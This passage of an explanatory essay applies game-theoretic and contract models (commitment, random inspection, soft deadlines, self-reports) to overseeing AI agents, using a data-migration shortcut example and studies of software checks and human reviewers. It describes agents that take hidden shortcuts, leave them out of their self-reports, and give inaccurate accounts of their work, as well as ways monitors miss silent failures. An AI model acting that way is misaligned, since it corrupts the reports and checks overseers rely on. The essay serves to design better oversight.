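The results improve if the agent discounts the future. Hajiaghayi and colleagues have the overseer react to each proposal only after a delay, so an agent that hides a good option loses something now and benefits only much later. If a gain in the next round is worth 90% of the same gain now, and payoffs are between 0 and 1, a delay of 47 rounds ensures that the agent never gains by sacrificing more than 0.1 in a round to influence the overseer. This works only if every option is worth some known minimum to the agent, or if the options satisfy other conditions, because an agent loses almost nothing by hiding a proposal that is worth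 almost nothing to it.

A delay of 47 rounds is useless in a plan with ten checkpoints, though it might suit a company that gives the same agent hundreds of similar tasks. The overseer must also commit to ignoring what she has learned until the delay is over. An agent that cares only about its present task doesn't plan across tasks, so she can learn from it quickly.

### Using a later decision to get an honest report

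The stopping rule can affect what the agent tells the overseer before the work begins. *Multi‐Stage Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Baiman and Heinle, 2010, preliminary draft) models a firm that pays for research and then decides whether to complete the project. Only the manager knows how much the research will cost, but both sides learn from it how much completion would cost. The manager can keep any money left over from the research budget only if the firm completes the project.

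For example, suppose the completed project is worth 100, and the research costs 5 or 13 with equal probability and always succeeds. Completion is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 200. If the firm can't commit to its later decision, it completes the project whenever completion costs less than 100. A manager whose research costs 5 can then claim that it costs 13 and keep the difference. The firm therefore has to pay every manager 13, which leaves it an average profit of 12.

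A firm that can commit does better by making completion depend on the manager's report. It promises to complete the project at any cost up to about 111 if he reports low research costs, but only up to about 86 if he reports high ones. Overstating the cost now makes him less likely to keep anything, so he will report a low cost honestly for a budget of about 11.2. The firm's average rises to 12.5. (The figures are invented and come from applying Baiman and Heinle's formulas.)

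To keep this promise, the firm must sometimes act against its own interest. After a low report, it completes projects that cost up to 11 more than they are worth, and after a high report, it abandons projects that would still have made a profit. Baiman and Heinle prove that this pattern holds generally in their model when costs are evenly spread. If the firm cannot commit, the second decision gives it no extra influence over the report, and the problem reduces to a single stage. A director who wants honest estimates from an AI agent could likewise tie later funding to its first estimate, but this would work only if the agent expects her to keep to the terms.

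### Where commitment can come from

The simplest way for the director to commit is to adopt a written rule before the work starts and show it to the agent. For the migration, the rule could require the agent to stop if the new system holds fewer records than the old one. Such a rule needs a condition that software can check and a stop that the director can't easily lift. The approved limit in the chemistry campaign doesn't meet the second requirement, because the researcher could raise it without anyone else's agreement.

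A separate reviewer can decide at the checkpoint whether the plan continues. Staw's results suggest that someone who didn't approve the first half will find it easier to abandon. This helps if redoing the work is better and the director is reluctant to order it. But if redoing it is impossible, a reviewer with the director's payoffs will also let the shortcut finish, because 4 is still better than 0. To prevent that, the director would have to ask the reviewer a narrower question, such as whether the agent followed the approved terms, and let the answer settle the matter with no power to overrule it.

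If permission expires at the checkpoint and the director does nothing, the agent loses its access and the work stops, so the shortcut doesn't go through just because she is busy or hesitant. Expiry constrains an attentive director less, because she can renew the permission. If renewal is no burden, she will renew and get 4. Expiry makes her threat to undo the shortcut credible only if the burden of renewing permission to finish exceeds 4, for example because she needs a colleague's consent or faces a long wait. A system could also enforce the 69-hour schedule by blocking renewal of permission to finish until the time is up.

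An overseer who will approve many more plans has a reputation to protect. Suppose that if she lets one shortcut finish, every later agent expects the same and takes one too. If she has the shortcut undone, she loses 4 now but keeps a gain of 6 on each later plan. If she values each plan at a fraction d of the one before it, undoing the shortcut is worthwhile when 6d/(1 − d) is greater than 4, that is, when d is above 0.4. This incentive depends on later agents knowing what she did. It can also disappear if everyone knows which plan will be the last. She would let a shortcut finish on that plan, so undoing one on the plan before it would protect no later gain, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier plan.

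Reversible early stages remove the need for a promise, because they make it better for the director to act than to give way. If she keeps the old database intact until the checkpoint, the agent can still redo the work, and she will want it to. If keeping the database costs her 1, she gets 9 from faithful work, compared with 4 if she had let the agent overwrite the old data. Redoing the work must be worth more to her than letting the shortcut finish, so the ability to restore the old database is not enough by itself, since restoring it gives her 0. Redoing the work must also leave the agent worse off than if it had worked faithfully. If the agent got 6 from redoing the work instead of 4, it would take the shortcut even knowing that she would make it start again.

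## What a checkpoint must reveal, what it costs and where to put it

Every remedy for the data migration so far assumes that the director sees at the checkpoint whether the agent took the shortcut. Real checks miss some shortcuts, sometimes stop honest work, and take time and money.

### How often a check must catch a shortcut

Suppose the director notices a shortcut with probability d and always acts on it when she does. A shortcut she misses is worth as much to the agent as one she lets finish, so the earlier thresholds for acting on a shortcut now apply to d. Faithful work earns the agent 5. If the director makes the agent redo the work, a shortcut earns it 8 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.75 for faithful work to earn at least as much. If she has committed to stopping the work instead, a shortcut earns it 8(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.375.

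The chance that the agent loses its gain from a shortcut is the chance that she notices it multiplied by the chance that she then stops the work. If both are 60%, the agent loses its gain only 36% of the time, which is slightly too little to deter it.

False alarms raise the required detection rate, d, because they make faithful work less rewarding. If she wrongly stops faithful work 10% of the time, the agent earns an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from it. A shortcut must earn no more than that, so 8(1 − d) ≤ 4.5 and d must be at least 0.4375. If stopping faithful work leaves her with −2, her own average falls from 10 to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. With a false-alarm rate of f, the required detection rate is 0.375 + 0.625f. A check that stopped plans at random would have d equal to f, so it could deter the agent only by stopping every plan.

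If a false alarm leads to redoing the work, and this leaves the two sides with 7 and 4 as before, the director needs d to be at least 0.775 but still averages 9.7. The milder penalty therefore requires a more accurate check but makes each mistake less harmful.

The two penalties also differ when the check is too weak to deter the agent. At d = 0.3, a director who has committed to stopping the work averages 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2, less than the 4 she would get with no check. If she makes the agent redo the work instead, she averages 4.9. She should therefore commit to stopping only if she is fairly sure her check is strong enough to deter the agent.

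The director's detection rate depends heavily on what she examines. In the weekend move, an agent that tests only a sample of the records leaves unnoticed damage on one weekend in ten. If she examines only the finished records, she will catch the partial testing at most 10% of the time. If she examines a log of which records the agent tested, she will catch it almost every time, provided that the agent can't edit the log. A monitor like LIVEPLAN's would miss it, because it checks only whether the agent validated its work at all, and testing a sample counts as validation.

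### Paying for inspection

In the migration, a check that deters the shortcut raises the director's payoff from 4 to 10, so it is worth up to 6 to her. She can spend less by checking at random. If a check always reveals a shortcut and she is bound to stop the work when it does, checking 37.5% of migrations is enough to deter the agent, as long as it can't predict which ones. But once the agent works faithfully, the checks find nothing and she will be tempted to skip them. She therefore needs to be bound to carry out the random checks, just as she is bound to stop the work.

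Inspection also costs money when the agent first proposes a plan. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* models an agent that sees the value of every option and may lie about it. The overseer knows only how each option's value is distributed and what it would cost to inspect. She can inspect the proposal or any other option, or accept an option without inspecting it.

She can't guarantee herself a fixed share of the first-best benchmark here. Suppose there are ten options, each worth 10 to her with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The best of them is worth 6.5 on average, and inspecting one costs 5.9. If some message from the agent would lead her to accept an option without inspecting it, an agent that favours that option will always send that message, and she averages 1. If she always inspects something first, she averages at most 0.65. With more options of this kind, her share of the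 first best shrinks towards zero.

The benchmark is therefore the most she could get from any rule that doesn't randomize, when she knows the distributions but not the agent's preferences, and those preferences turn out to be the worst possible for that rule.

Neither inspecting options on her own nor inspecting only what the agent proposes guarantees her a fixed share of even this benchmark. Suppose there are a hundred options, each worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and each costs 0.02 to inspect. Inspecting an option on her own costs more than she can expect to gain, so she picks one blindly and averages 0.01. If she asks the agent for a good option and inspects only that one, she averages at least 0.61. But if each option is worth 1 with probability 0.5 and costs 1 to inspect, she can never come out ahead by inspecting a proposal, while accepting one without inspection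 gives her 0.5 on average.

When asking the agent is free, the better of two simple rules guarantees her a third of the benchmark. Let A be the average value of the option that is best on average, and let B be the average of the highest value net of inspection cost, counting negative amounts as zero. She has two choices:

- She accepts the option with the highest average value without inspecting it, which earns A.
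- She lets the agent propose, inspects the proposal, and accepts it if its value minus its inspection cost clears a threshold. By the one-half guarantee, this earns at least B/2.

No rule can earn more than A + B against every agent, because an agent may prefer options with low inspection costs. Such an agent steers her towards these options whatever they are worth, so the ones she accepts before inspecting anything equally costly to inspect are worth at most A to her. For any other option she accepts, she has already spent at least its inspection cost, so these options add at most B. If M is the larger of A and B/2, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the benchmark is at most 3M.

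The guaranteed share rises to half if all options cost the same to inspect. The share falls if consulting the agent has a price, for example to a quarter when the price is a quarter of B. No fixed share is known for the whole range of intermediate prices.

The rule that skips inspection corresponds to approving a routine type of job without reading the plan. Skipping inspection is safe in the model because the overseer picks the option herself, so she can expect to get the average. If she accepted the agent's proposal unread, the agent could pick the worst case. The model also assumes that an inspection reveals x exactly. Reading a loosely worded plan reveals at most the value it guarantees, so she would have to use that value in place of x.

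### When dividing the work is worth the trouble

At a checkpoint, the director needs something to inspect. The director can judge half a migration only if the agent brings half the records into a finished state, which it might not otherwise have done. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, weighs this extra step against the benefit of monitoring.

In Kim's model, a project needs either one slow breakthrough or two faster ones. The overseer pays the running costs and can't see whether the agent works or idles. She can verify the end result and, if she has split the project, the completion of the first part. She rewards the agent for finishing and has to set a deadline, because otherwise the agent could idle forever.

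Suppose the whole project takes a month of work on average, or half a month for each of two parts, so that splitting causes no delay on average. With two months left, an agent that works throughout finishes 86% of the time if the project is whole and 91% if it is split. With half a month left, the figures are 39% and 26%, because two breakthroughs are unlikely to both happen in so short a time. Kim calls this the deadline effect. The overseer can offset it by extending the deadline when the agent completes the first part. An extension of half a month, which Kim's best contract would give here, raises the chance of finishing the split project from 26% to 50%, but it also makes the project cost more to run.

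The best arrangement depends on what the finished project is worth. If it costs 1 a month to run and the agent gains 0.5 a month by idling, Kim's formulas give these ranges:

| Value of the finished project | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Don't start |
| 1.5 to 1.65 | Keep it whole |
| 1.65 to 2.39 | Split it at first, then switch to the whole |
| Above 2.39 | Split it throughout |

For a project worth 2, the agent gets about 23 days to finish the first part. If it succeeds, its final deadline moves from day 26 to day 41. If it fails, it has three days for a last attempt at the whole project. (These figures are invented, apart from the formulas.)

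If splitting slows the work only slightly, the pattern stays the same. If it slows the work a lot, the overseer should leave the project whole unless it is very valuable. Under the best contract for a very valuable project, the overseer starts with the project whole, splits it partway through to monitor the agent, and makes it whole again near the deadline.

There is little evidence that AI agents idle, so the model's reward schedule matters less for them than the work added by the extra step. Kim's result is a reason not to demand another deliverable when little time or value remains. It doesn't cover an agent that completes the first part badly.

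### When only the agent knows how far it has got

Sometimes the overseer can't verify that the agent has reached the halfway point. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a two-part project in which only the agent knows whether it has finished the first part, and the overseer can verify only the completed project.

A single deadline works badly for this two-part project. If each part takes a month on average, an agent that hasn't finished the first part three days before the deadline has a 0.5% chance of finishing both, so it idles. The overseer would like to cancel the project then, but if she cancels whenever the agent reports no progress, the agent will falsely report progress.

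Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. Suppose the finished project is worth 6, running it costs 1 a month, and the agent gains 0.5 a month by idling. By their formulas, the overseer asks for a report after about 57 days. If the agent says it has finished the first part, it gets another 44 days to complete the project. If it says it hasn't, a probation begins, during which the overseer cancels the project at random, with the same chance each day. If the agent reports finishing the first part before she cancels, it gets 44 days from then. She can also draw the cancellation date at the start and keep it secret. Under this contract, the project is completed 83% of the time.

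The probation is long enough that the agent has no reason to lie about its progress. An agent that has made no progress could claim otherwise and idle for 44 days, but if it tells the truth and idles through probation, it can also expect 44 days before she cancels. An agent that has made progress would rather have its 44 days than risk cancellation.

The overseer does even better if reporting takes the agent a little effort, or if the first part is somewhat harder than the second. She does worse if she prevents the agent from learning about its own progress.

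An agent can also excuse a delay by reporting bad news, such as a software conflict that wiped out a day's work. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) models a project that is complete once a fixed time passes without a setback, where only the agent sees setbacks. The overseer sets a time budget and pays more for earlier completion. If the agent reports a setback when too little time remains to finish, she randomly either cancels the project or extends the budget to the minimum needed. This can happen repeatedly, so even a well-run project may run far over its original budget and still be cancelled. If she can't commit to the odds of cancelling, she does best to grant a longer budget at the start, which makes a late setback less likely.

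Both models assume that she can verify the final result and that the agent misbehaves only by diverting time or money. The data migration is harder because the agent could skip records that nobody misses for a month. The finished system may then pass her final check, and no schedule of reports would correct that.

### Before the step that cannot be undone

If a check takes the same effort whenever the director makes it, waiting can only add to what she knows. Waiting hurts her if the agent meanwhile takes a step it can't undo or does work she would have cancelled. She should therefore check after the facts that matter are known and before the next irreversible step.

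In the weekend move, this means checking between the test and the deletion of the old files. Before the copying starts, she can't learn whether it will damage any records, and after the deletion she can no longer save the backup. The check matters only if the agent tested just a sample, because deleting the old files does no harm after a full test.

These two requirements conflict when the facts emerge only after the irreversible step. Suppose the new system has an 80% chance of coping with Monday's orders, and nobody can tell before Monday. It is worth 10 to the director if it copes. If it fails, she loses 20 if the old system is gone, but only 2 if the warehouse can switch back. (These figures are invented.) She has three ways to proceed:

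- Approving the switch and the removal of the old system together is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Keeping the old system for another week, at a cost of 1, is worth 8 − 0.4 − 1 = 6.6.
- Trying the new system in one warehouse first, at a cost of 2, is worth 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 if the trial reveals three failures in four.

The best response here is to make the step reversible until she knows the facts. If she can't do that or run a trial, a checkpoint before the switch only lets her decide based on the chance of failure, and she should refuse if it is above one third.

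A late check can also make the director's threat to redo the work less credible. Halfway through the data migration, redoing the work is worth 7 to her, compared with 4 for letting the shortcut finish. Near the end, redoing it might be worth only 3. Even a check that catches every shortcut would not deter the agent then, because it can predict that she will let the shortcut finish. An early check that catches 80% of shortcuts would deter it, since only 75% is required. If she can't commit in advance to stopping the work, she may have to check before all the evidence is available.

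### How well software checks work

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, measured both missed hazards and false alarms for checkpoints that run just before an agent uses a tool. They tested seven models on 144 simulated requests in personnel administration and server management. The agent should pause on 120 of these, such as a request for a $500 bonus for Sarah in a company with two Sarahs. The other 24 were safe because the user had supplied everything the agent needed, including explicit approval.

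The software checked for missing inputs, queried the system to confirm that an action had worked, and used a separate language model to judge whether the user had authorised the action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared an agent under these checks with one under no safety policy and one that had only a written instruction to be careful. In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous requests blocked, and the second is the share of safe requests completed.

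| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 79.2% | 83.3%, 4.2% | 90.0%, 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8%, 91.7% | 63.3%, 83.3% | 87.5%, 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 29.2% | 75.8%, 8.3% | 90.0%, 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 45.8% | 81.7%, 62.5% | 90.8%, 91.7% |

Across all seven models, the software check blocked between 87.5% and 90.8% of hazardous requests and failed to complete between 8% and 25% of safe ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining hazardous cases to agents that declined before calling a tool, so the software had nothing to block. If so, fewer than one hazardous request in eight led to a harmful action.

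The gain in completed requests may not come entirely from the software, because agents in that condition were also told not to ask again once the user had confirmed an action. Agents given only the written instruction were not told this, and GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation it already had. The sample is also effectively smaller than 144 requests, because it consists of 24 originals with five paraphrases each. The 24 safe requests appear to come from only four originals.

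If these rates applied to the data migration, the director could easily deter shortcuts, because even with 25% false alarms she would need to catch only 53% of them. The false alarms would be the larger problem, because stopping the work each time would reduce her average from 10 to 7. But a superficial test is harder to define in software than a missing name or approval. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, where monitoring models had to find the decision that a user later objected to, the best score was only 0.52.

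### How well people review an agent's work

People have trouble finding errors in a long record of an agent's steps. The most direct evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). In the first of its three user studies, participants with a detailed display that mixed steps and summaries missed small but consequential errors made by an agent operating a computer. Three alternative designs showed that concentrating on the steps gives people useful context but can also lead them to trust the agent too much. A longer log may therefore make the director more confident without raising d.

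People may oversee an agent better by taking part in its work than by reviewing it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an agent that breaks its work into separate actions and lets the user intervene at each one. When sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent, taking part affected the results of the task and how well they understood it. The paper concludes that oversight requires participation in decisions as they arise, rather than better review afterwards. The study was small, though, and a spreadsheet task has fewer steps than a migration that runs all weekend. Participating at every step would also use up most of the time the director hoped to save by delegating.

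A reviewer's detection rate also depends on whether anything prompts them to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled programming study in which some of the agent's failures are visible and others are silent. The shortcut in the migration resembles the silent failures, because an agent that gains from a shortcut has no reason to draw attention to it.

To estimate both d and f, researchers need a test with known numbers of harmful and legitimate actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses such a design. Each of its 121 complete submissions covers 18 actions by an AI assistant, 11 that the task required and 7 that overreached. Participants later marked the actions that had gone ahead as fine, unwanted or uncertain. These answers help separate overreach that people failed to stop from overreach they didn't mind.

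Companies that run agents can count how often users approve a step or interrupt one, but these counts can't replace such a test, because a high approval rate could mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is reading. Suppose 5% of steps contain a shortcut. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the good steps approves about 94% of all steps. A careless reviewer who rejects 6% of steps at random also approves 94%, but catches only 6% of the shortcuts.

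The director can estimate her detection rate by having a colleague plant shortcuts in some of the work she reviews, but she would need a fair number of them. If she caught 12 out of 20, her estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Even this result wouldn't establish that her check is good enough, because the lower end is just below the 37.5% she needs to deter the agent if she binds herself to stop, and far below the 75% she needs if her only penalty is a redo.

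### Reports written by the agent under review

The easiest evidence to collect at a checkpoint is the agent's own account of its work. Sun and colleagues built a review procedure around such accounts. Before the agent carries out a plan, it looks for ambiguities that would affect the result and asks the user about any it can't resolve. Before it reports back, it reviews the adjustments it made and the limits of its results. It always reviews its results after it carries out a plan, makes ten tool calls or works for five minutes. It records what it finds in these reviews.

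This can help an agent that would otherwise forget to mention something. In the five research cases described earlier, Codex disclosed the key issue only when Sun and colleagues added a review step. But an agent that wants to hide a shortcut can leave it out of the review as well. If it does, and its report is the director's only evidence, d is zero. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, so this is a practical concern, whatever caused the inaccuracies.

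A separate check gives the agent a reason to report honestly, which makes its reports more useful. Suppose the director promises to let the agent redo any shortcut it reports, and commits to stopping the work if she finds one it hid. Reporting a shortcut earns the agent 4 and hiding one earns it 8(1 − d), so it will report if d is at least 0.5. In that case it also has no reason to take a shortcut on purpose, since faithful work earns it 5.

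This arrangement handles accidents better than stopping the work every time. If the agent takes the shortcut by accident 10% of the time, it reports each accident and redoes the work, and the director averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, compared with 8.8 if she had to stop. At d = 0.4, her check would still deter deliberate shortcuts, but an agent that had taken one by accident would hide it, because hiding it would earn 4.8 and reporting it only 4. (This calculation ignores false alarms and comes from none of the papers.)

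The separate check has to use evidence that the agent can't write or edit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian followed this principle by giving the authorisation check to a second model, which saw the conversation with the user but not the first model's reasoning. In the migration, the director could compare the number of records in the old and new systems herself, which would reveal skipped records even if the agent's report left them out.
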